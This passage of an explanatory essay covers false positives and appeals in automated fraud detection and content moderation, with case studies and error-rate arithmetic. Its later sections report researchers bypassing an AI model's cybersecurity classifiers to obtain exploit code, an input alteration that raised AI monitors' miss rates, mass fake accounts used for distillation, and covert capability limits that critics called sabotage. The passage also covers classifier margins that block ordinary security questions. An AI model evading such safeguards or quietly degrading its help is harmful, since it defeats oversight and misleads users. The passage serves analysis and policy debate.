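| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% |
| July 2026 (27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% |

Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, and HMRC closed most of the other cases later, so the programme looked far worse in November than it was. The final share isn't exact either. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that at one point HMRC deemed 5,600 people to have left the country because they hadn't responded. Silence is better evidence of having moved abroad than of intending fraud, but some of those people may have missed the letters. The number found ineligible fell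 by about 300 between March and July as claimants sent more evidence.

HMRC completed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. It backdated the missing payments, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people.

The errors came from data matching with a fixed cutoff of 12 weeks, and HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend a payment. The case therefore provides no evidence about machine learning, but it shows that the precision measured in a trial applies only to the whole procedure tested, including the checks that follow a match. A bank that removed a manual review after testing its classifier could likewise find that precision was lower than in the test.

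### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare allowance and choose which ones civil servants should check. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so errors in selection could fall more heavily on immigrants.

A high score led to an examination, but much of the damage came from the repayment rules that followed. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €300 of their own share unpaid could owe the full €10,000. Many families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal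 in January 2021.

Some investigations began without the model. Officials also stopped payments to groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. The number of ruined families therefore doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Even a perfect model would have caused great hardship under these rules, because it would have led officials to real but minor errors.

### Fraud markers that outlast a decision

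A bank can also share its suspicion of a customer with other companies. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, runs a database in which banks, lenders and insurers record suspected fraud. An entry, usually called a marker, can include a person's name, address, employment details and device identifiers, and stay for up to six years, according to Cifas' *Information for consumers*.

Cifas members are supposed to treat a marker as a reason for further checks. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6094969*, a ruling on a customer's complaint, notes that under Cifas's guidance a marker shouldn't lead to automatic refusal. In practice, people often discover a marker when a lender refuses them credit or a bank abruptly closes their account, according to Chambers and Partners (2022). The company that filed the marker doesn't have to tell them, says Setfords, a law firm. As with shared image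 databases, several refusals may rest on one company's judgement.

Even a low error rate matters because markers are kept for so long. Members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026*. Almost three quarters were linked to identity fraud or account takeover, and some entries exist to protect victims. Suppose 100,000 markers a year accuse the named person and 1% of those are wrong. If each lasted six years, about 6,000 people would have a false accusation on record at any time.

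Cifas has shortened the period for some younger people, but a second database can undo the benefit. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5827642*, a man whom Santander had reported when he was about 18 had his Cifas marker removed early, but his entry in another database, National Hunter, was due to stay for six years. The marker in the first ruling ran from the day the company reported it, not from the earlier application, so a slow report would prolong its effects.

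To have a marker removed, a person first needs to know what it contains. Cifas says it must supply a free copy of the data within one calendar month. According to Gherson's *Challenging a CIFAS marker*, the person can then complain to the company that filed the marker, then to Cifas, and finally to the ombudsman within six months of the final decision they are disputing.

The Financial Ombudsman Service expects solid evidence from a bank that files a fraud marker. Its *Fraud markers* asks for any fraud reports from other banks, account records and the reasons for thinking the customer took part in the fraud rather than being an innocent party. The customer may have much less evidence to offer. In the service's *DRN 5623832*, a woman said she couldn't provide any because she didn't know why the bank had filed the marker.

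A bank may file a marker after a classifier's alert, a report from another bank or an employee's own investigation, so a wrong marker isn't evidence that a classifier's score was wrong.

### Losses, speed and secrecy

Weak controls can also be very expensive. The US Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* reports that by September 2022, US auditors had identified $45.6 billion in unemployment benefits paid in four areas with a high risk of fraud. Michigan went from overly strict controls to weak ones. Bridge Michigan reports that the state's agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, and that a state audit found at least $3.9 billion in improper payments, which include honest mistakes as well as fraud. The state later waived more than half a billion dollars in repayments that it had demanded from people Dale called innocent.

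The case for stopping money before asking questions is strongest when a thief could move it within minutes. Child benefit, by contrast, is paid in small, regular amounts. At the 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so paying an ineligible family for four more weeks costs about £180. If all 9,300 ineligible claimants had two children, giving a month's notice before suspension would have cost less than £1.7 million, under 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the programme saved. The notice would also have given the 14,400 eligible claimants a chance to reply before they lost any money. HMRC adopted such a notice period in March 2026.

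Banks sometimes have no choice about restricting an account. Sanctions laws require them to freeze the assets of listed people. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects it is holding the proceeds of crime risks prosecution if it moves the money before the authorities consent or a waiting period ends. Telling the customer about its report to the authorities can also be a crime if that might harm an investigation.

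Keeping the reason for an account freeze secret can stop a criminal from destroying evidence or moving other assets. It also leaves an innocent customer with no explanation. An invoice might clear up the matter, but the customer doesn't know that anyone needs to see it.

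## What appeals correct and what they reveal

A customer who doesn't know why a bank froze their account can often appeal, but may have to guess which suspicion to answer. An appeal system should free people whom the operator restricted by mistake and show the operator how often it makes such mistakes. Many systems do both badly because the operator can't correct or count mistakes that no careful reviewer sees.

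Even a successful appeal may undo only part of the damage. *Meta Culpa*, by the blogger snarkygherkin, describes how Meta removed a three-month-old link to an essay on an international conflict, apparently as a cybersecurity threat. Meta restored the post after an appeal but left the account restricted. This is one user's story, but something similar happened in the Colombian police cartoon case, where successful appeals restored individual posts but left the faulty entry in place.

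### How mistakes drop out before review

To get the ban reversed, a wrongly banned person has to see the notice, find a working appeal form, decide that appealing is worth the trouble, and persuade a reviewer.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly banned | | 1,000 |
| See the notice in time | 80% | 800 |
| Can open the appeal form | 75% | 600 |
| Decide to appeal | 50% | 300 |
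| Win the appeal | 60% | 180 |

Together, the steps leave 820 innocent people banned, though no single step looks disastrous. An operator that measured its mistakes by successful appeals would find only 180 mistakes.

A notice may go to an old address, as it did for many people in Michigan, or to an email account that the ban has closed. The appeal form may require a login that no longer works. Many people who sent the Oversight Board comments on Meta's bans said they could not appeal or could not download their own content. The Board wants platforms to let people who have lost their accounts see the reasons and use the appeal form, for example on a status page. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that appeals are "opaque, impractical or unavailable" for many users, though he credits Meta with doing more about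 this than most social media companies.

People who do appeal make a weaker case when they aren't told why they were restricted. In September 2026 Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto, and told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Ault suspects an attempted hack because she found a record of suspicious logins. But like Noah in the Google case, she can't tell whether to send proof of identity or defend something she posted.

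### Who decides an appeal at Meta

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks the company leaves to people on its expert teams.

Users, however, describe appeals that end within minutes. Ault lost her accounts six months after that statement, and The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she had reached only AI chatbots. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she could not appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed would get her human support. SmarterArticles reports that another chatbot closed her request because she had "reached her limit of support interactions". Many people told the Oversight Board that Meta had refused their appeals within moments. One comment on the Oversight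 Board's *Public Comments Portal* says that appeals are "often auto-denied" and that users never learn which post caused the ban.

Meta's statement could still be true despite these accounts. A user might talk only to a support chatbot while an unseen employee decides the appeal. Software might reject some appeals as ineligible before they reach anyone. A person might also decide in seconds, enough time to recognise an abusive image but far too little to examine a 20-year-old account. ETCentric's *Meta Combines Facebook, Instagram Support into Single Hub* quotes a post in which Meta described its appeals as offering "AI assistance for eligible cases". Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing the share of disablement appeals that an employee examined and how long each examination took.

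Recovering a hacked account is a separate process from appealing a ban. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports a relative increase of more than 30% in successful recoveries in the United States and Canada that year. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the increase could be from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. The figure also doesn't cover people whom Meta banned for breaking its rules.

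The Oversight Board argues that an appeal is ineffective if it puts the same case through the same automated process. It suggests letting users write an explanation or mark a post as satire or news reporting, and giving borderline cases priority for human review. It considers this most important for offences that lead to an immediate ban.

### Reviewers who defer to the flag

A human reviewer who tends to agree with the machine adds little protection. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this tendency in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, but deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most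 experienced, the rate fell from 82% to about 45%.

Moderators do a different job, so these percentages don't carry over to them. But the same tendency would make appeals worse at both correcting mistakes and revealing them. Suppose 1,000 wrongly banned people appeal. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the mistakes reinstate 800 people, while reviewers who recognise 45% reinstate only 450. The second group's overturn rate is also lower, which the operator may take as a sign that its classifier is accurate.

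Reviewers don't always lean towards restriction. The testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents mostly approved dangerous commands. In both settings, people seem to have favoured the answer they had already been given.

Checking the reviewers' work may not help much either. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites a 2019 study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft decisions for internal quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court later sent cases back. Internal reviewers can share the blind spots of the people they check, and staff who measure their own organisation's accuracy may have little reason to find errors.

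### Anthropic's bans and appeals

For each half-year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many appeals succeeded. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The table adds the two previous periods, from Anthropic's January 2026 report and its earlier figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
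|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the share of bans that were wrong. The 10.6% figure covers only people who appealed, about 3.5% of those banned. Innocent people have more reason to appeal than guilty ones, so the rate among people who did not appeal may be much lower. The 0.37% figure counts every ban that nobody contested, and every ban that a reviewer upheld, as correct.

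The 0.37% can still serve as a minimum for the share of bans that were wrong, under some assumptions. Each overturned ban must have been a mistake, and not have been reversed merely out of goodwill or because of new evidence. Each must also be counted only once and be among the 11.4 million total bans. If so, at least 42,000 of those bans were wrong.

Estimating the maximum number of wrongful bans requires stronger assumptions. If reviewers recognised every wrongful ban that was appealed, and people who didn't appeal were no more likely to be innocent than people who did, then at most 10.6% of the bans, or about 1.2 million, would be wrong. If reviewers recognised only half of the wrongful bans appealed, the maximum would double to about 2.4 million. The assumption about people who didn't appeal could also be false, for example if many innocent users never saw the notice or if spammers used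 software to appeal every ban.

The mix of accounts matters just as much. Anthropic bans people for breaking its usage policy or terms of service and for using its products from unsupported regions, but it doesn't break down the totals by reason. The published totals would be the same if 90% of the banned accounts were fake ones that a program had created in bulk, and all of those bans were correct. In that case, the 42,000 mistakes would fall among the other 1.14 million accounts, and at least 3.7% of those bans would be wrong.

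The change between the last two periods is also hard to interpret. Bans rose about eightfold and the share of people who appealed barely changed, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. At the earlier success rate of 3.3%, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans instead of 42,000. A less accurate classifier, more careful reviewers, or one faulty update that the company later reversed could each explain the difference. The reports for both periods list the same grounds for a ban, so a new rule probably doesn't explain it, though the company may have enforced an existing rule much more often.

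None of these figures gives the false-positive rate, which depends on how many innocent users the system checked. If it checked 100 million innocent users, 42,000 known mistakes would be a rate of at least 0.04%.

### Contested decisions in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to contest platforms' decisions. Since the law took effect, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The total combines deleted posts, reduced visibility and suspended accounts.

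A 30% overturn rate can occur with a much lower error rate. Suppose 5% of a platform's removals are wrong, and its reviewers judge every appeal correctly. If 20% of users whose content was wrongly removed appeal, along with 2.5% of those whose content was correctly removed, about 30% of appeals will succeed. Estimates that don't depend on appeals can be very different. According to SmarterArticles, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that one to two of every ten removals the company made in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

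Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers more disputes, from April 2025 to March 2026, and shows how much the outcome depends on whether the platform supplies the evidence.

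| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Overturned by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

When the centre saw the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. Counting defaults would raise that figure to 88%, but a default shows only that a platform failed to cooperate. The 59% also includes complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up, and for posts they had removed, the figure was 52%.

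Suspended accounts fared worst. People sent the centre more than 14,000 disputes about suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. By the end of March 2026, it had received the content and decided the case in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about 35% of those cases: 25 of 56 on Facebook, 6 of 20 on Instagram and 14 of 56 on TikTok. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the disputed post, and sometimes sent only the text of the user's profile.

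About 45 suspensions in that group were wrong and about 87 were right. These few decided cases show almost nothing about the rest, so anywhere from 1% to 98% of the roughly 5,000 eligible suspensions could have been mistakes. Applying the 35% error rate to all of them would assume that the cases in which platforms supplied evidence were representative, and nobody outside the platforms can check that.

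A default decision favours the user but may change nothing, because the centre's rulings don't bind the platform. Decisions took 65 days on average. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so it can't help many of the people who face the most damaging accusations.

### Testing a promised error rate

Agarwal and colleagues, who all work at Meta, propose using appeals to test a platform's accuracy without estimating how many mistakes went uncontested. A platform first declares an error budget, the largest share of removals that it will accept getting wrong. Let D be the number of removals in a defined group, R the number it reversed on appeal, b the error budget, and ε the largest plausible share of reversals that were not real corrections. The platform missed its target if

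(1 − ε) × R / D > b

Their example has one million removals, 47,000 reversals and an error budget of 3%, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. To claim it met its target, the platform would have to argue that at least 17,000 of its own reversals, about 36%, were unjustified.

The test doesn't require the people who appeal to be typical. If many wrongly treated users don't appeal, R is too small and the test may miss a problem, but this can't cause a false alarm. The platform also doesn't have to wait for every appeal. In the example, it would exceed the 3% limit once about 64% of the eventual reversals had come in.

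For the method to work, each reversal must correspond to one removal in the group, and the reviewer must have used the same evidence, rules and standard as the original decision. The platform must also have set the error budget for that group before seeing the results. Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most common cause of an alarm. For example, a table of restored posts might combine successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after a faulty update.

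User reports can also reveal violations that a platform missed. For example, a platform might remove one million posts and later remove another 140,000 that it had first left up. If the million includes every other violating post it removed, by any route, and all 140,000 were real misses, the platform caught at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%, of the violations. That would break a promise to catch 95%.

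The researchers also warn against auditing a random sample, calculating an upper confidence limit for the platform's total number of mistakes, and raising an alarm if successful appeals exceed that limit. Genuine reversals can't outnumber actual mistakes, so the alarm can sound only if the actual number of mistakes also exceeds the limit. That happens at most 2.5% of the time if the limit has 97.5% confidence. When moderation gets worse, an accurate audit raises the limit too, and the alarm stays silent. If it does sound, the audit or the records are probably wrong.

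Anthropic's totals show how the main test could work for bans. Suppose the company had promised that no more than 0.1% of its bans would be wrong. Appeals overturned 0.37% of all bans, which would contradict that promise unless about 73% of the reversals were not real corrections. The test could never contradict a promise of 5%, because people appealed only 3.5% of the bans, and even if every appeal had succeeded, the overturned share would have stayed below 5%. Agarwal and colleagues say that an operator should report a test it could not have failed as uninformative instead of as a pass.

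The proposal is purely theoretical and has not been tested on any platform's data. It can show that a platform missed a target, but not that it met one. It gives less protection to groups that appeal less. It also gives operators an incentive to refuse more appeals, which lowers R without correcting anything.

EU law now requires platforms to publish their accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations caught), and to explain how they calculated them. The first reports in a common format, which should make platforms easier to compare, were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). But the law doesn't define accuracy, so a platform may report the share of its decisions that nobody overturned. It could then improve its score by granting fewer appeals. The law also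 doesn't require platforms to declare a target in advance, so there is no stated target to check appeal results against.

### Legal rights over scores and bans

European data protection law treats some automated scores as decisions themselves. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

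In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells fraud scores may be responsible for the refusals that follow, even if a bank employee formally approves each refusal.

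In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a human reviewer has only a token role. An Amsterdam appeal court ruled in April 2023 that Uber had made automated decisions when it deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had lost their income, so the effect was clearly significant. Someone who loses a purely social account would find it harder to show a significant effect.

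Lawmakers have been loosening these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most automated decisions that have significant effects and don't use especially sensitive data, such as health records. People still have the right to be informed, to comment, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

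The Digital Services Act regulates the restriction more than the score. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 15 requires yearly reports on moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools.
- Article 17 requires a specific statement of reasons when a service removes content or suspends an account for illegal material or a breach of its terms. The statement must disclose any use of automation, but it doesn't have to give the score or the threshold.
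- Article 20 gives users of online platforms, except very small ones, at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone.

If Meta let software alone refuse an appeal from a user in the EU, as many users suspect, Meta would break Article 20. A user in Toronto has no such right. Even in the EU, the articles may not cover an account that a service locks because it suspects the account was stolen, since Article 17 concerns what a user posted or did in breach of the rules. The Act covers AI chatbots only in part. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) deals only with the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. The GDPR applies to personal data more widely.

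Platforms have complied poorly with the duty to give reasons. They file their statements of reasons in a public database, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of it. Platforms often cited a breach of their terms without saying which term, and rarely filled in the field for a link to the rule. The database had no field to show that an action was against an account instead of a post, so platforms had to file such cases under "other".

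Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about restrictions without adequate reasons, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that the regulator has opened 26 proceedings, several of them about missing reasons or the handling of complaints.

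## Evasion, and false positives caused on purpose

An operator usually measures its classifier's errors on people who weren't trying to influence it. Once a score can lead to an account being closed, offenders have a reason to evade detection, and anyone with a grudge has a reason to get an innocent person flagged. Both kinds of manipulation can make the measured error rates badly wrong.

### Evasion as a game

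*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models evasion as a game between a spam filter and a spammer, in which legitimate senders don't alter their messages. The spammer gains from every message that gets through, but a heavily altered advertisement sells less. So the spammer disguises a message only if getting it through is worth more than the sales lost to the least damaging disguise that works.

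An ordinary filter, tested on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, at first missed 94 spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could make up to 20 small changes to each message, the filter missed all 481 spam messages and still blocked 2 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 99.5% to zero.

The researchers then built a filter that anticipates the spammer. For each message m, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into m:

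P(m | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as m

This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. It had fewer false positives partly because a spammer who knows the filter would rarely send obvious spam undisguised, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate. Similarly, once offenders learn to avoid a rule that triggers a ban, people who break it by accident make up a larger share of those banned.

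The result is optimistic because the filter had exact information about what the spammer could do and the penalty for each action. In one version of the experiment where both sides kept adapting, their strategies never settled. A disguise that worked in one round counted as a sign of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped it until the filter stopped treating it as one.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) assumes that anyone may adapt to a classifier, including people with nothing to hide. A "Jury" publishes a classifier, and a "Contestant" then decides whether to change the features the classifier uses. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant will make a change that turns rejection into acceptance if it costs less than 2.

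Their opening example is a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants pupils from homes with at least 50 books, and families will buy extra books to get a place only if they need fewer than ten. If the school publishes a cutoff of 50, families with 41 to 49 books will buy enough to get in. If it sets the cutoff at 59, a family with 49 needs ten more and won't buy them, while families with 50 to 58 buy the few they need. The school now admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but those families have had to buy books they won't read, and any of them that doesn't hear about the cutoff loses its place.

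Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when the cost function has this simple structure. For more general cost functions, closely approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a classifier that is merely better than its close alternatives. An operator therefore can't expect to calculate a rule that evasion will never weaken.

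### What evasion does to precision

A hypothetical service has a million accounts, of which 10,000 break the rules. Its classifier catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. Some violators then learn to evade it completely, while everyone else behaves as before.

| Violators who adapt | Violators restricted | Innocent accounts restricted | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
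| None | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | 90% |
| Half | 4,500 | 990 | 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 900 | 990 | 9% | 48% |
| All | 0 | 990 | 0% | 0% |

When half the violators adapt, the catch rate halves but precision falls by only eight points, so an operator that watches only precision may notice the problem late. The total number of restrictions also drops, from 9,990 to 5,490, which could look like success. The operator would see almost the same numbers if half the violators had stopped breaking the rules. It can distinguish evasion from deterrence only by examining accounts that the classifier did not flag.

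An operator that discovers the evasion will probably lower its threshold. If that brings the number of violators caught back to 9,000 but raises the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the number of innocent accounts restricted rises from 990 to 4,950.

### Who can replace a lost account

A lasting penalty can discourage evasion because the offender loses an account with each failed attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an AI developer could measure this effect. Paid testers try to get dangerous help from a model. The developer tells them when it would have banned them, without doing so, and adds the time needed to get a new account to their total time. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

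If a tester works for 40 hours and is banned 20 times, and each new account takes five hours to obtain, the bans add 100 hours, for a total of 140. If a new account takes six minutes, the same classifier and the same number of bans add two hours, for a total of 42.

New accounts are often cheap. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that, over the year to July 2025, underground sellers charged an average of $0.10 in Britain, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan for the phone verification that many services require. In Japan, SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo-identity rules. These prices understate the cost of replacing an account, because some purchases fail and an account may also need a payment method.

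Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the large-scale replacement of banned accounts. The company accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or roughly 670 per account, to train their own models. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Meta reported in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it had removed about 9,000 assets, such as accounts and Pages, run by a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself.

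Innocent people usually have one account, which they may have kept for years, and the rules often forbid them to open another after a ban. If a professional spammer could replace an account for $1, while a ban cost an ordinary user $500 in lost contacts, purchases and work, then 100 bans at 90% precision would cost the spammers $90 and innocent people $5,000. The bans may still be worthwhile if they stop enough spam, even though innocent people bear most of the cost.

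Lasting bans deter best when the offender has an established identity or few resources. The man who threatened a journalist on Instagram had more than 70,000 followers, whom he could not easily take to a new account. Clymer and colleagues consider a "novice" misuser with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience, for whom repeated bans could be a serious obstacle.

### Making identities harder to replace

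One response is to make new accounts more expensive or less useful. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger identity or payment checks for AI services and adds that switching between many accounts may create patterns a provider can detect.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied how such measures burden honest newcomers. In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate. Anyone can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name, so a newcomer may be a cheat who has changed names. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, because a cheat who takes a new name must then go through that treatment. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation than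 this, so some distrust of honest newcomers is unavoidable as long as players can change names freely.

An entry fee would let people trust newcomers but keep out some who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick's other proposal is a certificate that gives each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym in each community without revealing who they are. This would deter offenders by preventing them from returning under a new name, but it would also make false positives more harmful, because people banned by mistake couldn't return either. By the formula for thresholds, a ban that follows a person for life needs stronger evidence than one that applies only to an account.

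Anthropic has begun asking some users for government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and sometimes a selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The company offers an appeal form to users it bans after verification. If a provider also refused service to anyone whose ID it had linked to a ban, a wrongly banned user could regain access only by appealing.

### The safety margin

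When a classifier is easy to evade, an operator can make it stricter than it would need to be if nobody tried to fool it. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. As with the model's biology classifier, Anthropic deliberately has them block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. When the model launched in June 2026, the margin was much larger than for any of the company's earlier models.

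The margin works much like the school's higher cutoff. Someone who finds a small weakness in the classifier may get an answer to a request inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous, but getting an answer to a clearly harmful request takes a more powerful bypass. The margin also blocks ordinary security questions, and most of the users who ask them don't know how to make a question look safer.

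Anthropic soon made the classifiers even stricter. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

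Anthropic showed in tests that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and it described the reported requests as borderline cases of routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also caused the increase in false flags during routine coding mentioned earlier. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

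The 99% figure applies to one known technique and could fall as people adapt. Broader evidence comes from government researchers, who tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. But Anthropic thinks making any model completely resistant to such bypasses is probably impossible. It also didn't publish the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies it. For a developer who sends 200 harmless requests a day, an increase of half a percentage point would mean one extra flag a day.

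### Ray's robustness margin

Ray, cited earlier on blocked agents, formalizes the same tradeoff. The operator tolerates a violation in at most a share δ of tasks, and each task has H actions. Without an attacker, the operator can stay within that limit by setting the threshold so that the classifier misses at most δ/H of violations at each step.

Now suppose an attacker can alter what the classifier reads, within some limit, without changing the action itself. Let η be the most that this can add to the miss rate at any threshold. The guarantee weakens to

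share of tasks with a violation ≤ δ + H × η

To restore the original guarantee, the operator has to aim for a lower miss rate at each step:

new target for each step = δ/H − η

For a target of 5% and tasks of ten actions, the classifier can normally miss 0.5% of violations per step. If an attacker can raise that miss rate by 0.3 percentage points, the guarantee weakens from 5% to 8%. The operator can restore the 5% guarantee by aiming for a miss rate of 0.2%, but this requires a lower threshold, which will block more harmless actions. If the attacker can add 0.5 points or more, this method can't provide the guarantee.

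The margin has to be a verified upper limit, which is hard to obtain. Ray tested a single alteration on 11 language models used as classifiers, and it clearly raised the miss rate of eight of them, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The test used only one threshold, so it doesn't show the most an attacker could achieve.

Ray's other results suggest that a strict target can cause many false positives even without an attacker. With a miss target of 10%, one of the better models blocked 78% of harmless items. With a target of 5%, all 23 models had to block everything. Much of this was due to the small sample. Ray had only 35 violations and used half at a time for calibration, which is too few to support a 5% guarantee even if the classifier catches every one. An operator with more examples could do better, but examples of serious attacks are often scarce.

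### Visible and invisible safeguards

Keeping a classifier's rule secret can also slow evasion. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile, because details can leak and outsiders can often learn a rule by watching its decisions.

Anthropic tried secrecy with the limits on Fable 5's help with language-model development. The company estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In an explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that this takes time to get right. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

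The argument is coherent, since a classifier that nobody is trying to evade needs a smaller safety margin. But users could not check the claim about false positives, and a hidden downgrade produces few complaints that could test it.

Critics objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the covert limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage". When Anthropic gave up the secrecy, it said it would openly send flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and give software developers a reason for each refusal. Goldman reports that the company also warned of more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

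A service can tell users that it has restricted them and under which policy, while keeping the score, the threshold and the signs it uses to detect violations private. This lets an innocent person appeal and tells an offender much less about how to avoid the restriction, although repeated attempts would still reveal something.

### Getting someone else restricted

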